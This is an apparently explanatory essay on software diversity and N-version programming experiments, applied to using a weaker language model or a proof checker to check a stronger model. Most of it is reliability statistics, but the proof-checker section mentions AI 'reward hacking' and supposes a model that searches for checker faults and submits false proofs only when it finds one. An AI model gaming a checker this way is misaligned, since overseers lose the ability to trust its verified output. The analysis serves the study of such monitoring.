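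The average failure probability can also understate the benefit of using two versions. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second version only halves the average, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the upper bound that an assessor can place on the failure probability with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This would happen if good programs shared their few faults while bad ones had extra faults in different places. The second version would then mainly protect against the first being unusually bad.

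### Testing that makes versions more alike

Even programs written in isolation can become more alike when their developers test them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) models what happens when developers run a set of tests on each program and fix every fault the tests reveal. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a random program still fails on input x after it has been tested with the set t and fixed, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the sets of tests the developers might have used.

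If each program gets its own randomly chosen tests, both still fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If both get the same tests, the probability is

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

where T is the randomly chosen set of tests they share. The extra term arises because tests that happen to miss a fault in one program may well miss a similar fault in the other. Programs from the same population were independent on each particular input before the shared testing, and now they usually are not. For programs developed by different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, so shared tests could in theory make joint failures less likely.

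Shared testing can still be a good idea. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, developers can run both sets of tests on both programs. Each program then gets twice as many tests, which may matter more than keeping the programs different.

If the programs always give the same wrong output when they fail together, back-to-back testing can never reveal those failures, because it only compares outputs. Developers can then fix everything the testing does reveal without making joint failures any rarer.

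Suppose developers repeatedly compared the weak and strong models from the hard-question example and corrected every error behind a disagreement, without introducing new ones. The strong model's error rate would fall from 2% to 1.12%, and the weak model's from 20% to 1.12%. The models would then be wrong on exactly the same questions, so they would never disagree, and comparing them would no longer be useful for monitoring.

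Popov and Littlewood suggest treating other common influences the same way. For example, if managers send all the teams a clarification of the specification and it is wrong, it can introduce the same fault into every program. Training two language models on much of the same text, or correcting them using the same test questions, may create a similar dependence.

### A checker that might be perfect

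Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of unequal pair. The idea came from safety assessments for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system uses no software and is so simple that its designers might have been able to make that claim.

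Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails when it is needed. B is perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use, and pB is the probability that B is not perfect. The reactor is unprotected only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

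Imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary with the situation in the reactor. Once we know pA and pB, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail this time. The two events are therefore independent, and

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The difficulty functions give the same result. B can fail on an input only if it is imperfect, so θB(x) is at most pB for every x. Replacing θB(x) with the constant pB gives an upper bound with no covariance term, because a constant has zero covariance with any variable. The bound is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.

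For example, Littlewood and Rushby suppose that A fails 1 time in 1,000 and that there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect. The bound is then 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could affect both channels at once, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do, for a total of about 2 in 100,000.

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may depend on each other. Seeing A fail in a test might make the assessor wonder whether the engineers had misunderstood the requirements for both channels. The extra allowance is meant to cover this dependence. Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule, due to Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, that doesn't require the estimates to be independent. An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is below 1 in 10,000 can be at least 85% sure that the joint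 failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

A weak language model can't serve as channel B, because a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection and a weak model typically fails many times. If it is wrong on 20% of questions, pB is 1, and the bound on the joint error rate is just the strong model's own error rate. The weak model may be smaller than the strong one, but it is still too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly enough to make it plausible that it will never give a wrong answer.

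The operator's trust in the weak model resembles a claim of perfection in that both concern the model as a whole, but the trust covers only deliberate failures.

Even a perfect checker can only check what its specification covers. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which monitoring software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as its specification required, and this blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control.

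### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a much better candidate for channel B. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, a program that does this kind of checking, doesn't need to be able to find a proof itself, and the rules of logic are no harder to apply when the theorem is hard.

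Suppose a strong model's proofs are wrong 2% of the time and there is a 1% chance that the checker has a fault that could let a wrong proof through. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on accepted wrong proofs is then 0.02%. In the example with hard questions, the weak model shared the strong model's errors on 1.12% of questions, which is 56 times that bound.

The 1% is only an illustration, but the chance of a fault isn't zero. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past fault in the program's logic and the worry that there may be others. It also mentions the concern that AI systems will "reward hack", or find ways to pass the check without doing the task properly.

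The argument for multiplying the two probabilities requires the strong model to be no more likely to fail when the checker has a fault. A model that looks for faults in the checker, and submits a false proof only when it finds one, doesn't meet this condition. The two can still fail together only if the checker is imperfect, so pB remains an upper bound on the probability that both fail, but in this example the bound rises from 0.02% to 1%.

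A more common problem is that Lean may have checked a different statement from the one a reader cares about. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of them had Lean code. But in a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

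One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI never said that the code proved the full conjecture. Lean can't detect the mistake of assuming that it did, because Lean only checks the proof of the statement in the code.

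A proof checker gives much stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, but it needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, and that statement has to be the right one. People rarely have such a statement for a legal memo or a piece of advice. For that work, the operator still depends on a second, fallible model and on how many of its mistakes the strong model shares.

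## The Knight–Leveson experiment and other tests with human programmers

None of the formulas so far gives the joint error rate, so it has to be measured, which requires several programs for the same task, many inputs and an answer key. John Knight and Nancy Leveson used these in 1984 to test whether programmers who work separately produce programs that fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

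Students in advanced computer science classes wrote the programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Knight and Leveson gave them all the same specification, originally from an aerospace company, for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results using rules given in the input to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

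The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Researchers had used the task in an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that had come up there.

Each student received fifteen sample inputs, with the correct outputs, for debugging. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them.

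They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, 240 from intermediate steps and one for the launch decision. A program failed on an input if any of the 241 results differed from the reference program's, or if it stopped with an error. Knight and Leveson estimate that a system in use would take about twenty years to encounter a million unusual radar events.

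### How often the programs failed together

Six of the 27 programs never failed. The worst, program 22, failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average program failed on 702. On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight did.

The separate failure rates p1 to p27 determine how often this would happen if the programs failed independently. The probability that no program fails on an input is

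(1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27) = 98.1165%

The probability that exactly one program fails is the probability that none fails multiplied by the sum of p/(1 − p) over all the programs, which gives 1.8708%. If the programs failed independently, two or more would fail on the remaining 0.0127% of inputs, or about 127 in a million, but the actual count was ten times higher.

Chance can't explain the gap. If the true expected number were 127, the count would typically vary by about 11 either way. The observed count of 1,255 is about 100 times that far from 127. Knight and Leveson report a z-value of 100.5, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

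That figure measures how sure we can be that the failures were dependent, not how many failures a comparison would miss, which we can calculate from the same data. The programs failed 18,962 times, and 15,206 of those failures, or 80%, occurred on inputs where all 26 other programs were correct. If we pick one of the failures at random and check it against another program chosen at random, the second program fails on the same input only 1.8% of the time. Comparing the two would therefore expose about 98% of failures. Program 22 accounts for half of the failures, but leaving it out raises the share missed to 3.8% at most.

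False alarms would also be rare. On average, exactly one of two programs from this collection is wrong on about 1,400 inputs in a million, and the program the operator is checking makes half of those errors. A weak model that is wrong on 20% of questions would produce nearly 200,000 false alarms per million questions. The comparison works well here mainly because nearly all the programs are very accurate.

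### Why programmers made the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Many of the faults in only one program were ordinary slips. For instance, one student typed the wrong index in a function call, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were generally more obscure.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the cosines of small angles are nearly identical. For example, angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians both have a cosine of 1.0000 to five digits. The four programs failed in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each, but this fault made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

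Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked the angle at one of the points and concluded that the points were in line only if the angle was zero, forgetting that they are also in line if it is 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program failed too. Comparing the two programs would expose most of the failures this fault caused in the first program but none of those it caused in the second.

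In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson identify two kinds of cause for coincident failures. Some programmers made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked unrelated, but the programs failed on the same inputs because some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. This matches the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have made shared failures much rarer.

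### The programs as weak and strong pairs

Knight and Leveson also counted the joint failures of every pair with one program from each university, to test whether the programs failed independently. The same counts show what would happen if an operator used one program to check a more accurate one. The table below shows this for seven such pairs, calculated from their data.

| Strong program (failures) | Weak program (failures) | Both fail | Exposed errors | False alarms |
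|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 323 | 0 | 613 |
| 8 (323) | 26 (883) | 110 | 213 | 773 |
| 8 (323) | 22 (9,656) | 36 | 287 | 9,620 |
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 71 | 0 | 356 |
| 7 (71) | 20 (936) | 2 | 69 | 934 |
| 25 (97) | 3 (2,297) | 94 | 3 | 2,203 |
| 25 (97) | 6 (1,149) | 0 | 97 | 1,149 |

Program 20 fails on every input where program 8 fails. An operator who used program 20 as the checker would audit 613 disagreements and find no errors in program 8. Program 22 fails ten times as often as program 20, but using it as the checker would expose 89% of program 8's errors. Finding them would take about 9,900 audits, and the same number of random audits would find only about three errors.

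A checker's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which errors it will expose. Program 20 catches 69 of program 7's 71 errors but none of program 8's, a difference that the average of 98% hides. A checker that works well for one program may be useless for another.

The table counts every coincident failure as a missed error. This is too pessimistic if the operator compares all 241 results, because some of the wrong results may differ. Knight and Leveson's counts don't separate failures with identical wrong results from those with different ones.

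Whether two programmers were at the same university made little difference. Pairs of programs from different universities failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with about 40 times for pairs from the same university.

### The critics

Avizienis, the co-inventor of N-version programming, disputed the experiment's significance, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and answer them one by one.

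The critics argued that students are not professional programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' own experiments also used students. Avizienis pointed out that his students worked in the summer for pay, but Knight and Leveson saw no reason this would prevent similar mistakes. In their own experiment, the program of a participant with more than ten years of professional experience failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none.

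Another objection was that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification had six pages, while the one for a flight-control experiment by Avizienis, Lyu and a colleague at UCLA had 64. Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which makes programs more alike. The UCLA researchers themselves had concluded that they overspecified part of the design. Both tasks were small by industrial standards, and Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their result might not extend to other applications.

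The critics also blamed what they considered a casual development process and too short an acceptance test. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's published method and that the students had tested their programs before submitting them. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

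The evidence is against Kelly's suggestion that systematic testing would remove the shared faults. In a study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Bishop gives a similar example from KFK, an experiment with three reactor protection programs. Only 12 of the 104 faults found in that project came from the specification, but after acceptance testing such faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

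The critics' main evidence was that the UCLA project had found very few identical faults. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that a count of identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can also make programs fail on the same inputs. The UCLA researchers had not published failure rates or tested for independence.

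Avizienis also objected to the word "experiment" because it implies a repeatable procedure. Knight and Leveson had published their procedure and specification, and Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the work with programs written by language models.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger arguments in most of these exchanges, but later results partly support their critics' claims about the development process. In a flight-control experiment by Lyu and He, teams followed stricter rules for communication and testing. According to Bishop, the resulting programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3 for the Knight–Leveson programs. Only two faults occurred in more than one program. A better process seems to reduce shared faults along with other faults.

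### An effect of the task itself

Bishop also warns that the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with OR, so the result is true if any condition is true. If a program wrongly computes one condition as true, the result is wrong only when all the other conditions are false. Otherwise the mistake is hidden, which Bishop calls error masking. As a result, the inputs that reveal a mistake in one program also tend to reveal mistakes in the others.

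Suppose all the other conditions are false on 1% of inputs, and each of two programs independently miscalculates a condition 1% of the time. Each program then visibly fails on one input in 10,000. If these visible failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in 100 million, but they do so on one in a million, which is 100 times as often. Yet when one program visibly fails, the other also fails only 1% of the time, so comparing their outputs would miss few failures.

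Bishop and colleagues discovered the effect in PODS, a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. They switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often. In the second group, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0. The two could never be wrong on the same input, so a comparison would expose every failure. Programmers had made these mistakes themselves, whereas Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance among planted errors.

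### The same task in America and Hong Kong

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) analyse twenty programs that sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified. The programs estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four faces of a half-octahedron. They must also detect and ignore failed sensors.

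To find a bad sensor, a program makes six comparisons, one for each pair of faces. If one face is faulty, its three comparisons should give inconsistent results. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports that three programs relied on the assumption that three inconsistent comparisons would always have a face in common. Five programs, from three of the four universities, mishandled cases with four inconsistent comparisons.

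The same oversight made one of the five programs fail whenever four comparisons were inconsistent, but made another fail in only three of the fifteen ways that four comparisons can be inconsistent. Walker and Caglayan conclude that unrelated misconceptions can also produce coincident failures. Bishop describes how two different faults in the part of the program that diagnoses sensors did this. Using too many sensors or too few gives a wrong acceleration, and both mistakes tend to occur when a sensor's status changes.

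Bishop estimates that a majority vote among three of these programs improved on a single program by an average factor of four, whereas the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about thirty. The improvement also varied greatly between trios. Between 60% and 80% of the possible trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, but a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

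Lyu, one of the critics, later repeated the task in Hong Kong. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports on 34 programs that teams of four undergraduates wrote in C in 2002. The teams used a corrected specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests. In 100,000 further tests, 30 of the programs never failed. The other four failed twice, 618 times, 1,351 times and 2,760 times.

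Pairs of these programs failed on the same input 57 times, and no three ever did. Cai and colleagues present this as support for N-version programming. Their counts support a stronger claim than they make, because independence would predict about 63 coincidences, slightly more than they observed. But the total combines pairs that differ from independence in opposite directions. Programs 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, about three times the expected number, while programs 22 and 29 never failed together, although independence predicts 17 times. With only four failing programs, the overall count is weak evidence that independence holds in general.

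Program 34 was involved in every coincidence. Its programmers had hard-coded the expected intermediate result for one test case instead of computing it, so a good record in the acceptance test was weaker evidence of correctness for this program than for the others.

Cai and colleagues also claim that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one, but they mistakenly divide the 57 coincidences by the 5,984 possible trios, as if each coincidence affected only one trio. Each pair of programs belongs to 32 trios, and a coincidence between the two makes the majority vote wrong in all of them. Correcting this reduces the range to about 30 to 600 times, which is still a large improvement.

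Some of the same mistakes appeared in both projects, which were seventeen years apart. The specification requires programs to keep only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading. Eleven teams in the NASA project forgot this step, as did four in Hong Kong. In both projects, shared faults were most common in the display module, which was one of the easiest parts. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid it too little attention. An input can therefore have a high value on the difficulty function without seeming difficult.

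A fault can also appear in many programs even when few faults are shared. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a system test of twenty programs that uncovered 61 distinct faults. Only seven were shared, but similar faults occurred in as many as fourteen programs. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to detect with ordinary testing.

### Several versions or one good one

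In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton argued that several versions could still beat one good one, even if their failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson's data help to show why. A majority vote of three programs chosen at random from their 27 fails on about 37 inputs in a million. A single random program fails on 702, so it would have to be made nineteen times more reliable to match the vote. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often than a single program.

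It is uncertain whether the same money could achieve that. Knight and Leveson complain that only one university experiment, Shimeall and Leveson's, compared N-version programming with alternatives such as more testing or formal verification. Bishop adds that N-version programming inspires the most confidence when each version is already unlikely to contain faults.

The argument also assumes that the versions are about equally good. Program 8 fails on 323 inputs by itself. Programs 3 and 20 fail together on 325 inputs, so a majority vote among all three fails on at least 325. Replacing program 8 with program 2, which never failed, would still produce 325 failures. An operator with one strong model and weaker checkers should therefore be wary of letting the majority decide. Auditing the disagreements avoids this problem.

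### Finding faults by comparing programs

Back-to-back testing uses disagreements to find faults that developers can then repair. Susan Brilliant and Knight calculated how long this takes in a preliminary study, which Knight (1987) included in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. Suppose a fault causes failures on a share p of inputs. With an answer key, testers would need 1/p random inputs on average to find it. Without a key, they compare the program with a second one. On a share r of the first fault's failures, a fault in the second program produces the same wrong output, so the testers see no disagreement.

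If each fault is equally likely to cause a failure by itself, finding the first one takes

(2 − r) / (2 − 2r)

times as long as it would with an answer key. When half of the failures overlap, the search takes 1.5 times as long, and when 90% do, it takes 5.5 times as long. If the overlap is complete, the testers never find the fault.

The delay is fairly small because testers can either find the fault directly or first find and repair the fault in the other program that was hiding it. If the second fault never causes a failure by itself, testers can only find the first one directly, and the factor is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 for an overlap of 50% and 10 for an overlap of 90%. Brilliant and Knight found that complete overlap was very rare among the faults in the Knight–Leveson programs and that partial overlap was much more common.

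Repairs could help even with programs 8 and 20. Program 20 fails alone on 613 inputs in a million, so testers would notice its first failure after about 1,600 inputs on average. If one fault caused all its failures, repairing it would let program 20 expose program 8's errors from then on. Program 20 actually had two faults, so the first repair might not be enough. Correcting a language model's answers one at a time, as in the earlier example, does not have this effect, because each correction leaves its other answers unchanged.

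The number of faults that back-to-back testing finds depends on what testers do when programs disagree. Bishop reports that it found 31 of 33 faults in a rerun of PODS, but only 18 of 27 in a study of the Knight–Leveson programs and 123 of 270 in another experiment. The PODS researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement and tested again after each repair. In the other two studies, a fault counted as found only if a majority vote identified the faulty program, so faults were missed when two wrong programs outvoted a correct one. Even so, back-to-back testing found as many faults in the Knight–Leveson programs as methods that required more work.

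The PODS rerun also revealed a fault in programs that the researchers had considered perfect. The programs had all passed an acceptance test that was wrong.

A program can also check itself by running again on a slightly different input. Knight and Paul Ammann tried this on seven faults from the Knight–Leveson experiment. When a program failed, they moved each radar point by 0.1, on a plane where coordinates run from −40 to 40, and ran the program again. For four of the faults the second run was always right, but for one of the others it still failed 87% of the time. A second run exposes a fault only if the small change moves the input out of the region where the program fails, and those regions vary greatly in size.

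### When correct programs disagree

Correct programs can disagree even on a task that seems to have only one right answer. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that this can happen when the programs' decisions depend on numbers of limited precision.

Suppose two programs must each shut down a machine when the temperature reaches 100 degrees. They calculate the temperature by different but equally accurate methods, and one gets 99.9999 while the other gets 100.0001. Only the second program shuts the machine down, even though the difference is negligible. Rounding both results first doesn't solve the problem, because two nearly equal numbers can still round in different directions. Brilliant and colleagues show that no method can guarantee consistent results for such comparisons.

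Programmers can avoid the problem by making the programs agree on a common value before each decision. Bishop warns that this restricts the programs' design and may make them more alike. He also notes that the disagreement is harmless in many control systems, because new measurements arrive a moment later and move the value away from the boundary.

Knight and Leveson tried to prevent such disagreements by giving every student the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. All the programs therefore used the same tolerance, but two results could still fall on opposite sides of its limit. An auditor who investigates such a disagreement will find that both programs meet the specification.

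## Diverse programs in service and in large collections

Railways and aircraft makers were using pairs of programs before Knight and Leveson ran their experiment. A system in service has no reference program to check against, so its designers must decide in advance what it should do when the two programs disagree.

### Systems that stop when their programs disagree

The Gothenburg signalling system began trial operation in May 1978, and Rail UK calls it the world's first computer-based interlocking. An interlocking allows a signal to clear only when the route ahead is empty and its points are locked. In *Computer Controlled Interlocking System*, Andersson and Hagelin explain that two teams each wrote a program that works out the commands for every signal and set of points about once a second. Each command carries check digits for detecting errors. The system sends the command from one program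 with the check digits from the other, so the equipment beside the track can reject any command on which the programs differ.

The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 uses the same idea. Slats and flaps are movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The control system disconnects if the outputs of its two programs differ by more than a set threshold, which allows for rounding differences between correct programs but also lets small errors go unnoticed. If an aircraft can't do without a function, a backup has to take over. In the Airbus flight controls that Bishop describes, when a pair of computers disagree, that pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software replaces it.

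None of these systems has to work out which program is wrong, because each has a safe state, something it can always do without causing danger, such as showing a red light. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) quotes advice from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. A system with a safe state can require all its programs to agree and go to the safe state when they don't. For a system without one, the standard suggests a majority vote or, if there is no majority, something like taking the middle value.

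Stopping when two programs disagree is also safer than letting three programs vote. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults and, to be pessimistic, that all faulty programs share the same fault. Two programs that must agree are unsafe only if both are faulty, which has a probability of 1%. Three programs that vote are unsafe if at least two are faulty, which has a probability of 2.8%. Bishop calculates that the difference can be as large as a factor of three. However, 18% of the pairs contain exactly one faulty program, and these pairs will sometimes stop when a single good program would have continued.

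### A red light for a language model

It is unclear what the safe state would be for a language model's output. If a system used the weak model's answer whenever the two models disagreed, it would be using that answer every time, since the answers are the same when they agree, and the strong model would contribute nothing.

Holding the output back until someone has audited it works well for a change to a program that can wait a day. It works less well for a nurse who needs to know a drug dose now, or for a model halfway through moving a company's files, because stopping there could leave both copies incomplete. Some decisions have a safe default. For example, a company could refuse a payment unless both models approve it, just as some protection systems shut down a plant if either program signals a shutdown.

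Even where a safe state exists, using it too often is a problem. With the error rates of 20% and 2% used earlier, the weak and strong models disagree on at least 18% of questions. A railway that showed red that often for no reason would be unusable. The railway and aircraft systems can stop at every disagreement because both of their programs are very reliable.

### What the service record leaves out

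A log of disagreements contains no entry for a wrong command that both programs issued. In Gothenburg, such a command could come from the parts the programs shared. Andersson and Hagelin write that both programs used the same mathematical description of the safety conditions and the same data about the tracks. Signalling and traffic experts had to examine the description in detail and test it in a simulator, because comparing the programs could not reveal a mistake in it.

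An accident might eventually expose such a mistake, but accidents are too rare to give a useful estimate of how often programs fail together. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, write that a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use, can therefore include diversity only as a benefit of unknown size.

Van der Meulen describes a four-year study in which Les Hatton and Andy Roberts ran nine commercial seismic data packages on the same input with the same settings. All nine were written in Fortran from the same or similar published algorithms. Their results differed in the first or second decimal place, which Hatton and Roberts attributed entirely to software errors. They also found that the disagreement was not random. At most one of nine different results can be right, so the comparison proved that there were many errors, but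 a result that several packages shared could still have been wrong.

Ilir Gashi, whose work van der Meulen also summarises, studied bug reports for four database servers: PostgreSQL, Interbase, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle. He checked whether the bugs reported for one product also made the others fail. Very few did, and none affected more than two products. Many of the bugs gave wrong results without crashing or warning the user, and running two different products side by side would have exposed most of these. But bug reports only cover failures that somebody noticed. If all four servers gave the same plausible wrong answer, users would be less likely to notice it, and comparing the servers' answers wouldn't reveal it.

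### Measuring a difficulty function

Unlike these records, programming contests provide a very large number of programs for one task and a way to mark them. The University of Valladolid runs a website, the Online Judge, where anyone can submit programs for set problems and have them marked automatically. By May 2004 it had received more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems, mostly from people aged 18 to 25.

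Van der Meulen's thesis includes a study in which he, Julian Bentley and Peter Bishop used some of these programs to measure a difficulty function, which until then had only been a theoretical idea. They chose a simple physics problem that asks for an object's displacement, given a velocity and a time. They ran the first program from each of 2,529 authors on all 40,401 pairs of whole-number inputs in the permitted range. About 76% of the programs were right for every pair.

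The most obvious feature of the difficulty function was a step between negative and positive velocities. Negative velocities were harder because 189 programs gave a distance, which is never negative, instead of a displacement. The programmers were not necessarily careless, since the website had two versions of the problem and one specified the distance. Two programs written from that version would give the same wrong answer for every negative velocity.

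Without those 189 programs, the function was almost flat: on nearly every input, about 16% of programs failed. Two programs chosen at random failed together on 2.6% of inputs, the rate expected if their failures were independent, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts for a flat function. With the 189 programs included, the rate was still only 4% above the one expected under independence.

The average matches independence because it mixes two kinds of pair, so it doesn't show that any particular pair fails independently. About three-quarters of the other faulty programs failed on at least 99% of the inputs. Two of these programs fail together on almost every input, while a pair that includes a correct program never fails together.

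Bentley and his colleagues suggest that the function was flat because one simple formula covers all the inputs. They expect more variation in problems where some inputs must be handled differently from others.

### Pairs from tens of thousands of programs

van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, studied such a problem. Start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. The sequence from 3, for example, is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which has eight numbers. The program receives two numbers and has to find the length of the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. van der Meulen and Revilla had 36,123 programs for this task and tested them on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50.

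About a quarter of authors didn't consider that the first number might be larger than the second, and their first programs answered 0 whenever it was. Only 1.7% of first programs gave the sequence from 1 a length of four instead of one. This mistake changes the answer only when no other sequence in the range is longer than four, so a program with no other fault fails on just three inputs: (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

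Suppose an operator uses a program with the common mistake to check one with the rare mistake. The checker fails on 1,225 of the 2,500 inputs. Both programs fail on (2, 1), but one returns 0 and the other returns 4, so they still disagree. The comparison therefore exposes all three of the stronger program's failures, but they are among 1,227 disagreements. Auditing the same number of random inputs would find one or two of them. In practice, an auditor would probably do much better, because they would soon notice that the checker fails whenever the first number is larger.

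Van der Meulen and Revilla removed the worst programs step by step to see how the benefit of a second program depends on program quality. At each step they calculated how often a randomly chosen program failed and how often two randomly chosen programs failed together. The first rate divided by the second is the gain from adding a second program. A gain of 100 means that when one program fails, the other also fails 1% of the time, so comparing their outputs exposes at least 99% of failures.

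While the remaining programs were still unreliable, the gain was close to what independence predicts. As the programs became more reliable, the gain levelled off at around 100, although under independence it would have kept growing. The difficult inputs also changed. Programs that mishandled the order of the two numbers dominated the difficulty function at first, then programs with mistakes at the ends of the range, and finally programs with mistakes in calculating the length. Inputs that are hard for average programs may therefore be easy for good ones.

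The pattern held on average across sixty problems and 89,402 programs. The average gain was 68 for programs that failed on 0.1% to 1% of inputs, and 135 for programs ten times as reliable.

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, offers a simple explanation for the levelling off. Suppose a share β of one program's faults is also in the other, and the remaining faults cause failures independently. If each program fails with probability p, then

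P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)²p²

For unreliable programs the second term is larger, and the result is close to independence. For reliable programs the first term dominates, and the gain approaches 1/β. A gain of about 100 therefore suggests that programs have about 1% of their faults in common. With β at 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Each program fails on | Gain | Gain if independent | Failures shared by the second program |
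|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 9.3 | 10 | 10.8% |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

Programs that fail on 10% of inputs fail almost independently, but they still share about a tenth of their failures. More reliable programs share far fewer of their failures, even though they are much further from independence.

In Bishop's model, developers can reduce β by testing the two programs differently. If they remove nine in ten faults from each program in a random order, the share of faults in common falls from 1% to 0.1%. If they remove faults from both in the same order, the share stays at about 1%, assuming common faults are as easy to find as others.

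Results vary widely between problems, which the averages do not show. In one problem, the task is to find the last nonzero digit of N!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. The most reliable of the incorrect programs all failed on the same input, 9,375, which is 3 × 5⁵. Comparing two of these programs would reveal that failure only if they gave different wrong answers.

### Different programming languages

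A popular way to make programs more different is to write them in different languages. van der Meulen and Revilla compared pairs of programs in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) with pairs drawn at random from equally large groups. The gain was 13% higher for C with Pascal, 7% higher for C++ with Pascal, and only 2% higher for C with C++. If a random pair shares 1% of failures, a 13% higher gain reduces this to about 0.9%.

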